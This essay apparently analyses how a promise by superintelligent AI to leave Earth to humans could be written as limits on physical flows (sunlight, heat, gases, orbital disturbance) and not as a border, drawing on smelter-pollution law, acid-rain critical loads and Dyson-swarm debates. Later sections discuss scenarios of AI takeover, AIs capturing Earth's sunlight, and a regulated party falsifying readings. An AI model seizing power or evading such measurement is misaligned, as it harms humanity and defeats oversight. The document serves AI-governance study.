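# Guaranteeing Earth to humans by limits on physical flows instead of borders

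## Borders, flows and what a guarantee to humans could limit

Several writers on the far future of artificial intelligence have proposed reserving Earth for humans in a world with superintelligent AI. Such systems would be far more capable than people at nearly every task and able to build in space on the scale of planets. They would take what they want from the rest of the solar system, or the galaxy, and leave Earth to humans in a stated condition. In this report, a guarantee is their promise to leave Earth in that condition, and the bound party is the AI system or systems whose conduct the guarantee restricts.

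The drafters of a guarantee could write its terms in two ways. They could draw a spatial border, a surface around Earth that the bound party may not cross, whatever the effect of crossing. Or they could set a flux budget, which limits what may reach Earth in measurable physical quantities. A flux is the amount of something (energy, matter, particles) passing through a unit of area in a unit of time. The budget would set a minimum for sunlight and maximums for heat, changes to the air and disturbance of Earth's orbit.

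Neither form of guarantee makes the bound party keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is worst when one side keeps growing stronger and so has less to lose by breaking an old bargain. The wording still matters because a bound party that means to comply has to know what complying requires, and humans need a way to check. Preferably they would check by independent measurement, meaning readings they can take without relying on the bound party, using instruments and physics they understand.

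### What a border does well

A border is short. A clause banning every AI-built object within two million kilometres of Earth fits on one line. A breach is a yes-or-no fact, since a probe is either inside the line or outside it, and humans who find one inside need not show that it hurt anybody. (Law has the same distinction, between trespass, which needs only entry, and nuisance, which needs harm.)

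Another argument for borders is strategic and goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In 2025 the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied it to conflict between humans and AIs in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Suppose two enemies would each get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side then does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Schelling argued that the two sides settle on limits that stand out to both, such as a river, a shoreline, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. He called these limits focal points. Goldstein quotes a passage on islands in which Schelling wrote, "Except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree."

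A flux budget consists entirely of matters of degree. If the bound party may dim the Sun by 1%, why not by 1.1%?

Goldstein cautions, however, that focal points such as borders work best when both sides have something equivalent to lose, and AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. Their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving them a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a frontier to respect. The Earth guarantee reverses this by giving humans the enclave. The analysis also covers only AI of roughly human-level power. Goldstein excludes much stronger systems, comparing them to humans who step on ant-hills, a case where strategic models don't apply. A shoreline is therefore a good limit between rough equals, but it is unclear how much of the argument applies when one side is superintelligent.

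Numbers can also become focal points. Goldstein mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955 publishing price lists that set a penalty for each hostile act. Publishing the lists would itself create a focal point. A published table of physical limits might work the same way. For sunlight, the amount that arrives now already stands out without anyone decreeing it.

The best argument for a border is probably that it requires little foresight. People drafting terms for a superintelligence cannot list everything it might send them. A flux budget permits any flow they forget to limit, while a border keeps out even machines they never imagined. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with safety specifications, which are mathematical descriptions of the effects an AI system may have. Engineers often replace a vague term such as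 "harm" with something they can measure, as a flux budget does with each flow it limits. The measure may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system starts optimising against it.

### What a border misses

A border is a little less simple once the guarantee has to define what counts as crossing it. A spacecraft counts, but light is harder to classify. Every machine in the solar system gives off some infrared radiation, and some of that radiation reaches Earth, so if light counts, the bound party is in breach from the first day. If light does not count, the bound party can harm Earth by heating it from outside the border without breaking the terms.

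Humans could also be harmed by losing sunlight, and a ban on entry does not oblige anyone to let it through. Collectors near the Sun could take Earth's light without coming near the border, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that superintelligent systems would not spare even the small share of sunlight that reaches Earth.

A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a survey of work on protecting the boundaries around people, describes a version of this on the ground. AI systems automate the whole economy and wait until humans can no longer run it. Then they stop maintaining the machinery, and people die even though no system has intruded on anyone. The survey's compiler replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be theft. That seems right, but it depends entirely on the promise. A border doesn't include a duty to supply,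 so someone must have written that duty down beforehand.

### Where the idea of reserving Earth comes from

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) traces the idea to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) and to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1998), which they summarise as a proposal to let AIs and enhanced humans pursue their goals away from Earth while ordinary humans pursue theirs here. Moravec had already published the scheme in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He proposed that people could improve their own biology within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, a subsidised income and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

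Moravec's line restricts who may reside on Earth but still lets much cross it. High taxes push robot companies' large and dangerous facilities out to the asteroids, but the companies keep trading with Earth. Moravec also anticipates limits on flows in two ways. He worries that activity elsewhere in the solar system could threaten Earth, and suggests that the laws built into the companies might extend to planetary defence. He also says the Moon may be off limits, "especially to enterprises that change its appearance", which would limit changes to what people see from the ground.

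Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last, so his forecast does not amount to a guarantee. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of his 1998 book, he predicts that "tame" superintelligences will protect humans "for a while" but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones. A draft passage printed with Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* goes further, describing an expanding region of computing machinery that absorbs whatever it meets, including entire alien biospheres, and keeps them running as simulations.

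Baum and Owe make a moral case for a permanent division they call the Earth-Cosmos Binary. It would preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and devote the rest of the reachable cosmos to "radical optimization", which means rearranging it into whatever has the most moral value. They present this as a compromise in which neither side gives up much, because Earth is such a tiny part of the cosmos. They leave the question of where to draw the boundary to future research.

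Much depends on how large the preserve is. Baum and Owe note that it could take in the entire solar system, or even the Milky Way, and still leave almost everything else for optimisation. If it includes the solar system, nobody can build collectors around the Sun. But a bound party that starts out from this solar system would then give up the nearest star and every planet it can reach quickly, and Baum and Owe expect optimisation to begin just outside the boundary. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A flux budget could reserve that share for Earth and leave the rest to the bound party, which would then give up far less than under a border around the solar system and may be more likely to make the promise for that reason.

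Baum and Owe write that preservation requires "maintaining conditions within some range", not stasis. This definition suits limits on physical flows better than it suits borders, but they attach no physical quantities to the range.

A separate line of work starts from much smaller boundaries. The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in the *«Boundaries/Membranes»* compilation, uses "boundary" for an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency who goes by davidad, hopes to base AI safety rules on protecting such boundaries. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* the interviewer suggests that this protection will not be enough and that things like clean air and clean water will need to be specified separately, and davidad agrees.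 A commenter then raises the question of amounts, asking how much of a toxin one person may feed another before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in a breath or a little alcohol is acceptable. The commenter could find no general rule.

### Counting what crosses a surface

In the same dialogue, davidad mentions modelling a fluid by dividing it into cells and recording the net flow across each cell's boundary. A flux budget treats Earth as one such cell. Its drafters first choose a reference surface where they will count flows, such as the top of the atmosphere. The surface must be closed so that nothing from outside can reach Earth without crossing it, but crossing it is not in itself forbidden.

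The radiation passing through the surface can vary with place, direction, frequency and time. Physicists describe it with spectral radiance, L(x, Ω, ν, t), which is the power arriving at place x from direction Ω, at frequency ν and time t, per unit of area facing that direction, per unit of solid angle (the size of a cone of directions) and per unit of frequency. A full record of L describes everything about how radiant energy enters except its polarisation.

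Adding up over place, direction and frequency gives the total power entering at a given moment:

P(t) = ∫ ∫ ∫ L(x, Ω, ν, t) cos θ dν dΩ dA

Here θ is the angle between the incoming ray and the inward perpendicular, and the cosine accounts for a slanting beam spreading over more of the surface. Integrating P over time gives the total energy, and dividing that by the length of the period gives the average power.

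One square metre facing the Sun at Earth's average distance receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight of all wavelengths, a figure called the total solar irradiance. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is its radius, but has a surface area of 4πR², so the average over the whole globe, night side included, is a quarter of 1,361, or about 340 W/m². Clouds, air, ice and ground reflect about 30% of this. Earth absorbs the remaining 238 W/m² or so, which most accounts round to 240.

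To hold a steady temperature, Earth has to radiate as much energy to space as it absorbs from sunlight, about 238 W/m². A perfect radiator at absolute temperature T emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting σT⁴ equal to 238 gives Earth's effective temperature, about 255 K (−18 °C). The ground is warmer, about 288 K on average, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared that the surface emits, and a large part of what escapes to space comes from colder air higher up. One percent more sunlight would add about 2.4 W/m² to what Earth absorbs and raise the effective temperature by about 0.6 K, before clouds, ice and water vapour respond.

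Earth can shed its heat because nearly all of the sky is very cold. Warm structures in space would send extra infrared inward, and large mirrors could reflect Earth's own infrared back. Measurements of inward radiation at the reference surface would include both, wherever the structures were. But added greenhouse gas would warm the ground without changing the radiation flowing inward across that surface, so a budget has to count matter as well as radiation.

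A limit on total power alone would be a poor guarantee, because the integral discards everything that went into it:

- **Place.** One percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts. Focused on 1,000 square kilometres, it would deliver more than a thousand times the intensity of direct sunlight. A ceiling that allowed a 1% excess in the total would allow this.
- **Direction.** The total is the same whether light comes from one small disc in the sky or from all over it, but only the disc gives day and night.
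- **Frequency.** A watt of X-rays counts the same as a watt of visible light. Plants can live on only one of them.
- **Time.** Six months of darkness followed by six months of doubled sunlight adds up to a normal year.

### Floors, ceilings, cumulative caps and gravity

Nobody could write a separate limit for every value of L, since there are infinitely many. Drafters would have to divide the surface into patches, the spectrum into bands, the sky into regions and time into intervals, and then limit the average of L for each combination. Finer divisions leave less room for the tricks just listed, but they require humans to measure more.

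A flux budget can then have an exact definition. It is a closed reference surface together with a list of entries. Each entry names one quantity (visible light on a given patch, say, or the mass of a certain gas), an interval for averaging, and limits on the inward flow F:

m ≤ F(t) ≤ M at all times, and ∫ [F(t) − B(t)] dt ≤ C

The floor m is the least that must arrive, and it imposes a duty that a border does not. The ceiling M is the most that may arrive. The baseline B is the natural or agreed level from which the parties measure change, and C caps the total excess over B since the guarantee began. Some entries need only one of these limits; X-rays, for example, need no minimum.

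Cumulative caps are meant for flows that build up, such as long-lived gases, rather than for heat from a short pulse, which radiates away. Even an inflow of one kilogram per second adds up to about 32 million tonnes over a thousand years. The drafters also have to decide whether a shortfall in one year can offset an excess in another, as the formula above allows.

Measuring flows against a baseline is difficult because natural flows vary. The Sun's output changes slightly, and dust and meteors fall on Earth every day. When a reading departs from the baseline, humans still have to show who or what caused the change. This attribution is easier with a border, because the presence of an AI-built probe inside it is usually enough evidence.

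Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because that relieves the pressure to keep optimising. The budget does well in this respect, because a bound party that keeps every flow between its floor and its ceiling has fully complied and gains nothing under the guarantee by doing more.

Gravity does not fit a scheme of limits on physical flows, because by Gauss's law the net gravitational flux through a closed surface depends only on the mass inside it. If the bound party moved a planet past Earth, the planet's pull would act on Earth but add nothing to the net flux, since whatever part of its field enters on one side leaves on the other. The Moon likewise contributes no net flux through the top of the atmosphere, even though it raises the tides.

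The guarantee needs a term that limits gravitational effects on Earth. A body of mass M at distance d accelerates the whole planet by GM/d², where G is the gravitational constant. It accelerates Earth's near side more than its centre by roughly 2GMR/d³, where R is Earth's radius, and this difference stretches the planet. People would notice the stretching as higher tides. They would not feel the acceleration of the whole planet, because they and the ground fall together, so they would have to detect it by tracking Earth's motion against other bodies. A changed orbit stays changed after the passing mass has gone, so the limit on orbital change has to be cumulative.

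## Smelter fumes: how law moved from entry to measured harm

Lawyers dealt with flows across borders mainly in disputes over smoke. The best-known dispute began at Trail, British Columbia, where a Canadian company smelted zinc and lead in a gorge of the Columbia River, about seven miles north of the United States. The ores contained sulphur, so smelting them released sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures crops and trees. In 1925 and 1927 the company put up two stacks 409 feet high and greatly expanded production. By 1930 the plant was emitting 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day, and some of it drifted down the valley into the State of Washington, where it did damage without anyone from the smelter crossing the border.

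J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, found that it had done harm and paid some farmers, but the settlements stopped in 1928 and the two governments took over the dispute. A joint commission assessed the damage before 1932 at $350,000. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay that sum, and any later damage was left to three arbitrators: Charles Warren from the United States, Robert Greenshields from Canada and Jan Hostie from Belgium. Their decisions of 1938 and 1941 appear together in *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952).

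### What the United States could prove

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. The tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from 1932 to October 1937, of which $16,000 was for timberland and the rest for other land. It rejected claims for livestock, for property in the town of Northport and for businesses whose customers had grown poorer. It found no proven damage for the three years after October 1937.

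The United States also sought damages for "violation of sovereignty", the closest the case came to a claim for crossing a border. The tribunal awarded nothing for this because the only loss listed was the cost of the United States' own investigations, which it held the treaty did not cover. It declined to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty, so the case does not settle whether a harmless crossing is lawful.

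The arbitrators could find no earlier international case on air pollution, so for the rule on future conduct they drew on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. They concluded that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, "when the case is of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. This is a demanding test, but they were less strict about the amount of damages, following an American rule that a reasonable estimate is enough where the wrong itself makes precision impossible.

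Both sides agreed that the trees were in poor condition, but the cause was harder to prove. American experts mostly blamed sulphur dioxide, while Canadian experts mostly blamed insects, disease, drought, careless logging and fire. Neither government had surveyed the timber in January 1932, when the period for damages began, so the tribunal had to work from a survey of 1927–28 and allow for everything that had burned, died or grown since. It called this "an unnecessarily difficult task". If the drafters of a guarantee to humans did not record a baseline, anyone assessing damage later would face the same difficulty for the whole planet.

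The best evidence came from automatic sulphur dioxide recorders, which each government had installed in the valley. Witnesses on both sides believed that surface winds carried the gas south. But the recorders often registered gas almost simultaneously at points many miles apart, which a surface wind could not explain. The tribunal therefore rejected that theory and proposed that the gas travelled in a higher layer of air and came down when the morning sun warmed the ground and stirred the valley air. Two technical consultants then spent almost three years testing this with balloons, aircraft and more recorders, and their measurements supported it.

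### Limits that changed with the weather

The 1941 decision set hourly limits on sulphur that depended on the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. A yearly cap would have suited this valley badly, because the same ton of sulphur could disperse harmlessly on a gusty afternoon or come down on a field after a still night. To measure turbulence, the consultants' team built a wheel with 22 cups that could turn but not spin freely. The tribunal defined "bad", "fair", "good" and "excellent" turbulence by the instrument's readings over half an hour.

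The limits below, in tons of sulphur per hour, come from *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, the United Nations text of the award. They applied in the growing season, April to September, when the wind was not "favorable". A favorable wind had to blow at five miles an hour or more, for at least thirty minutes, in a direction unlikely to carry gas over the border.

| Time of day | Bad turbulence | Fair | Good | Excellent |
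|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 2 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 a.m. to 3 hours after sunrise | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 hours after sunrise to 3 hours before sunset | 2 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 hours before sunset to sunset | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Sunset to midnight | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The limits were strictest around sunrise, when gas that had collected overnight would come down. In winter the same limits applied when the wind was unfavourable, and somewhat looser ones applied in some favourable winds. When it rained or snowed, the smelter had to cut emissions by two tons an hour.

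A second control used the concentration in the air at Columbia Gardens, six miles below the smelter and still in Canada. In the growing season, if the recorder there showed 0.3 parts per million or more for two consecutive 20-minute periods and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or stop them entirely if turbulence was bad. The restriction lasted until the reading had stayed at 0.2 or below for an hour. In winter the trigger was 0.5 parts per million for an hour. The tribunal expected concentrations near the border to be 0.6 to 0.75 of those at Columbia Gardens, so the summer trigger corresponds to roughly 0.18 to 0.23 parts per million near the border. An interim rule in 1938 had been much laxer, with a trigger of 1 part per million for an hour in humid daytime air.

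The smelter ran the instruments, kept the original records and sent monthly sulphur accounts to both governments, whose investigators could inspect the plant and the recorders. This arrangement was reasonable for a mining company, since American scientists understood the equipment and had used their own recorders in the same valley. It would be a weaker safeguard if the regulated party could falsify readings in ways no inspector could detect.

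The United States had asked for a simpler scheme, with a fixed payment due whenever the recorded concentration stayed above a set level for a set time, without proof that fumes had killed a tree. The tribunal refused because it thought the scheme would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

The award required the smelter both to obey the limits and to avoid any damage for which American courts would grant compensation in a private suit. If damage occurred even though the smelter had obeyed the limits, the award still called for compensation, but only once the two governments had agreed on how to handle claims. A flux budget probably needs a similar duty to compensate for damage, in case some limits are set too high or some flows are left out, although the parties would have to argue about causes again with every claim.

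After 1942 either government could ask for a change to the limits, and if the other objected, a panel of two or three scientists would decide.

Weeks after the decision, the technical consultants noticed that its wording mistakenly covered all the sulphur dioxide leaving the smelter. Small amounts always escaped from the blast furnace and other operations, so a literal reading of the table's zero limit would often have required the entire plant to shut down. The arbitrators wrote to both governments in May 1941 to confirm that the limits applied only to untreated gas from the roasting plants.

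### Invisible particles on an Oregon ranch

Within a single country, an owner with a complaint like Stroh's can sue in an ordinary court for trespass or nuisance. *Trespass and Nuisance*, a chapter from a law casebook, explains that trespass protects the exclusive possession of land, so an owner traditionally received at least a token sum for an intentional entry that did no harm. Nuisance protects the use and enjoyment of land against things like smells and noise. Many courts had distinguished the two by asking whether a tangible object had entered the land.

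The Supreme Court of Oregon's *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959) tested that distinction. Reynolds ran an aluminium plant near Troutdale that gave off about 800 pounds of fluorides a day, as gases and as particles too small to see. Some settled on the Martins' land and contaminated the forage their cattle ate and the water they drank. The trial judge found that the fluorides had made the land poisonous to livestock and awarded $71,500 for lost grazing and $20,000 for the brush and weeds that had overrun the unused pasture.

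Reynolds argued that this was at most a nuisance. The distinction made a large difference to how much it might owe, because Oregon allowed six years to sue for trespass but only two for other injuries to land. A trespass claim covered all the damage from August 1951 to the end of 1955, while a nuisance claim covered only 1954 and 1955.

The company's lawyers said that trespass needed a direct "breaking and entering", and that drifting fumes could not amount to one. Justice O'Connell replied that each particle that landed was a physical intrusion, and that only its size distinguished it from an obvious trespass. Size was a poor test, because courts had already found trespass in falling shotgun pellets, drops of molten lead and soot. Some had even found it in vibrations from blasting, where no object lands. O'Connell preferred to consider the intruding thing's force or energy. He defined trespass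 as any intrusion on the owner's protected interest in exclusive possession, whether by visible matter, invisible matter or "energy which can be measured only by the mathematical language of the physicist".

This brings the law of entry very close to a law of flows. O'Connell saw that if energy can count as a trespass, a neighbour's porch lamp might be one too. In an earlier Oregon case, the court had refused damages to a cinema owner after a neighbour's floodlights interfered with the outdoor screen. O'Connell answered that a ray of light could be a trespass "under the appropriate circumstances", for example if someone focused sunlight through a lens and set fire to the lot next door, but that diffuse light ordinarily would not be. Judges therefore had to weigh how strong the intrusion was and what use of the land it disturbed, and he admitted that this nearly merged trespass with nuisance.

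The passage on energy is weaker authority than it looks, because the Martins complained about particles and the court could have decided for them without mentioning light. The chief justice agreed with the result but did not join the attempt to reconcile it with the floodlight case.

Reynolds also pointed out that it had installed a fume collection system, which it described as the most efficient known in American aluminium plants. The Supreme Court of Oregon held that this made no difference, because a trespasser is liable even without fault. A guarantee to humans should probably work the same way, so that a bound party that did its best and still overheated Earth would have broken its promise.

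O'Connell thought trespass needs no damage partly because intrusions used to start fights. But he thought the most important reason was an owner's feeling that others should leave alone what belongs to him. Humans may feel this way about Earth. A flux budget would not satisfy that feeling, because it allows any visitor whose effects stay within the limits.

### Why later courts demanded proof of damage

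If invisible particles count as entry, almost everyone is a trespasser, including any driver whose exhaust settles on a garden. The Supreme Court of Alabama addressed this problem in *Borland v. Sanders Lead Co., Inc* (1979). The Borlands grew pecans and other crops and raised cattle on 159 acres across the road from a smelter that recovered lead from old car batteries. The smelter filtered its smoke through fibre bags in a "bag house", which can catch more than 99% of the lead when it works properly. The bag house had caught fire twice, and the Borlands said lead and sulphur compounds had built up on their land.

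The trial judge ruled against them because he believed that complying with the state's air pollution law protected a company from such claims, and because the farm had become more valuable as industrial land. The higher court rejected both reasons. The statute preserved private claims, and the rise in price was irrelevant to people who wanted to farm. If a higher price could defeat their claim, a factory could in effect take its neighbours' land by making it usable only for more factories.

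The judges adopted the Oregon approach but attached a price. Where pollution drifts onto land, the owner must show four things:

- an invasion that affects exclusive possession,
- an intentional act that led to it,
- reasonable foreseeability that the act could have this result, and
- substantial damage to the property itself.

Ordinary trespass does not require the last of these, real damage. Someone who walks across a field uninvited is liable even if they harm nothing, but a smelter is liable only if its lead does real damage. In *Born v. Exxon Corp*, the Supreme Court of Alabama later repeated that not every indirect invasion counts as trespass.

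Washington adopted the Oregon rule in 1985 for particles from a copper smelter, according to *Trespass and Nuisance*, but required "actual and substantial damage" to prevent masses of trivial claims from neighbours. In 1998 a federal court in Kentucky also accepted that invisible industrial chemicals could trespass, but found no liability because there was no actual harm. California's supreme court was less willing to extend trespass to energy. It held in 1996 that the electric and magnetic fields from power lines were intangible, and that homeowners had to show physical damage to their property, not just a fall in its price.

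These courts widened the idea of entry to include flows, then had to add a threshold of harm to make it workable. A spatial border around Earth that counted radiation as crossing it would probably need measured limits too. It would then carry the burden of proof that people hope to avoid by choosing a border.

### Critical loads: asking what the soil can bear

A lawsuit usually comes after the damage. European governments faced acid rain from thousands of sources in dozens of countries, and they wanted a limit they could calculate beforehand. They had signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, and its 1985 sulphur protocol required a cut of at least 30% in emissions or in the amount crossing borders. The rule was simple but did not account for where the acid fell. Some soils neutralise acid for centuries, while thin soils on granite can do so only slowly.

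The alternative was to base limits on how much pollution the places receiving it could take without significant harm. A Nordic working group agreed on scientific definitions of "critical loads" for sulphur and nitrogen in 1986 (German Environment Agency, 2016), and a workshop at Skokloster in Sweden developed them two years later. The *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions* (1994), signed in Oslo, made the idea part of a treaty. It defines a critical load as a quantitative estimate of exposure to one or more pollutants below which, "according to present knowledge", specified sensitive parts of the environment suffer no significant harm.

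For acid, the estimate is a balance between what arrives and what the soil can neutralise. Calcium, magnesium and similar elements, known as base cations, do the neutralising. If too much acid arrives, the soil's chemistry changes and plants get fewer nutrients, which, as IVL's *Impacts of air pollution* explains, makes them more vulnerable to frost, drought and pests. In simplified form, the largest acid input the soil can take is

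L = W + D − U + A

W is the supply of base cations from weathering rock and D is the supply from rain and dust. U is the amount of these cations that growing trees take up and loggers carry away. A is the acidity that can drain out of the soil without harming roots or streams. Chemists measure all four in equivalents, a unit of electric charge, per hectare per year.

For a forest soil with the invented but plausible values W = 400, D = 200, U = 150 and A = 250, L is 700 equivalents. One equivalent of sulphur in acid form weighs 16 grams, so if sulphur were the only source of acid, the forest could take 11.2 kilograms of it per hectare per year. But nitrogen compounds also acidify soil, so the Oslo negotiators assigned only part of the acid allowance to sulphur. PBL's *UNECE Crit*, a Dutch description of the critical load database, calls this part the "sulfur fraction". With a fraction of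 0.6, this forest's sulphur limit would be about 6.7 kilograms.

To connect that limit to anyone's chimneys, the parties use a table they call a sulphur budget. Each entry is a calculated contribution from one emitting area to the sulphur falling on one receiving area. If country i emits E_i and a fraction a_ij of it lands in area j, the deposition there is

D_j = Σ a_ij E_i

This is attribution by weather model, and it works because governments report their emissions. (Scientists can also trace a pollutant from measurements in the air, which matters when somebody is hiding the source.)

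The *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions* is much weaker than a requirement to stay below critical loads. Parties must keep sulphur below those loads in the long term only "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs". Their firm obligations are national emission ceilings. The protocol refers to a plan for closing at least 60% of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical level, and asks countries whose ceilings fall short of that to "make every effort" to do more. If the forest above received 20 kilograms in 1990, closing 60% of the gap would still leave it with 12, or 1.8 times its limit.

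The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol extended the approach to nitrogen, which harms ecosystems by acidifying them and by fertilising them, which lets plants that thrive on extra nitrogen crowd out those adapted to poor soil. In the convention's modelling for the early 2020s, acid deposition exceeded critical loads on roughly 4% of Europe's mapped ecosystem area, while nitrogen exceeded its nutrient limits on around 60%. Sulphur came mostly from burning fuel, and power stations could switch fuels or clean their smoke, but much of the nitrogen is ammonia from farms, which is harder to capture.

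Governments are revising the Gothenburg Protocol. To support that work, *CCE Status Report 2026* (Geupel, Plha and colleagues, 2026) maps nitrogen limits based on field evidence, which come as a range for each type of habitat. It compares a map that uses the minimum of each range everywhere with one that uses the values countries submitted. A country that picks the top of the range can shrink the area counted as over the limit without reducing its nitrogen.

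## Solar collectors around the Sun: a minimum of sunlight and a maximum of heat

The Trail smelter harmed its neighbours by sending pollution over a border. A machine in space could harm Earth in a similar way by sending it heat, but it could also harm Earth by blocking sunlight. A question on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, describes a case that combines the two. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* considers how badly off Earth would be if an AI nice enough to leave it alone turned the rest of the solar system into solar collectors. Such an AI would have fully respected a spatial border around Earth.

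### Collecting a star's light

In his 1937 novel *Star Maker*, Olaf Stapledon described structures that enclose a star, and the physicist Freeman Dyson brought the idea into science in 1960. Dyson reasoned that a growing civilisation might eventually use all its star's light. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* that the energy would then have to leave as waste heat, so astronomers could search for such civilisations by their infrared glow.

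People call the structure a Dyson sphere, but *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* (Smith, 2022) concludes that a large array of separate satellites, called a Dyson swarm, is a better design than a solid shell. A star exerts no net pull on a rigid shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred. A swarm needs no master plan. Wright compares it to a forest, where trees grow independently but together form a canopy that blocks the light.

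Wright estimates that all the solar panels in Earth orbit cover very roughly 0.1 square kilometres and block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light. A shell around the Sun one centimetre thick, at Earth's distance, would take about as much material as Earth. Forecasters often assume that swarms of solar collectors will appear within a few years of AI systems taking over AI research. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, argue that such forecasts should consider more carefully what building a swarm would take. A guarantee meant to last for centuries has to deal with swarms even if sceptics are right that none will be built in the next decade.

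### Would an AI leave a gap for Earth?

Some people who want to speed up AI development argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky responds by comparing Earth's sunlight to a small part of a billionaire's fortune. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that enclosed the Sun and left a gap for Earth would give up that share of the sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it; he would have to want something that the money buys.

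Perhaps humans could pay for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two invented countries. Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in 6 hours and fifteen buns in 4, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, making thirty hot dogs and thirty buns takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades thirty buns for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country still ends up with thirty of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

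But this assumes that both countries continue to exist. Trade did not save horses when cars arrived, because the work of many horses was no longer worth the price of their hay. Humans could outbid a superintelligence for sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

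The argument also depends on at least one AI trying to capture all the sunlight it can. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI systems on harder and harder problems, which rewards tenacity, and would treat an easygoing system as a failure and build another. A commenter on the post gave a good counterexample: AlphaGo, the Go program, often lets its lead shrink to half a point near the end of a game, probably because its designers trained it to win regardless of margin. So a highly skilled system doesn't have to take everything it can. Still, one AI that does would be enough to shade Earth, unless the others stop it.

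Yudkowsky's estimate of the share of sunlight that must be left for Earth is too low for some designs because, as another commenter pointed out, it treats the Sun as a point. If the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance, light from the whole solar disc can reach Earth only through a hole about 430,000 km in radius. That is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, or some 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. The hole also has to follow Earth around its orbit, so collectors would have to steer aside or turn edge-on whenever they were about to come between Earth and the Sun. The builder could not avoid this by keeping a permanent band clear along Earth's path, because every free orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it. A larger share helps Yudkowsky's argument but is awkward for replies that depend on the share being tiny.

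The builder could use lamps to make the guarantee easier to meet if the minimum were written in watts per square metre. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* argues that anyone able to build a Dyson swarm could probably also light Earth artificially, so that people on the ground would see almost no difference. The party bound by the guarantee could then switch off Earth's daylight, and drafters who object to that would have to require light from the Sun itself.

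### Slight concern, trade and promises

The most popular reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI might care about humans a little, and that this would be enough for it to spare them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that sparing humans would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Over the long run, preserving Earth would probably require giving up less than a billionth of the resources the AI could reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it.

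A small motive can fail, however. The AI may be so impatient that even a month's delay matters. Several AIs may be racing each other, so that any that slowed down would fall behind. Or the AI may never act on the motive, just as people and organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities. Allowing for these possibilities, Greenblatt puts the chance that small motives exist and suffice at around 70%.

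Commenters also noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, which makes him a poor example of a man who gives nothing away. Yudkowsky's answer is that Arnault gives to causes he likes, and that there are far more possible causes than dollars. One commenter imagined a future AI refusing to spare Earth because every retired AI model would then want a planet too. The counterargument is that humans are asking to keep something they already have. An AI has to decide what to do with the people on Earth, but it doesn't have to decide about every other conceivable charity. This seems a fair point, but having to make that decision doesn't give the AI a reason to care about them. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares had argued at length over whether AIs would be slightly nice, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* treats their disagreement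 as unresolved.

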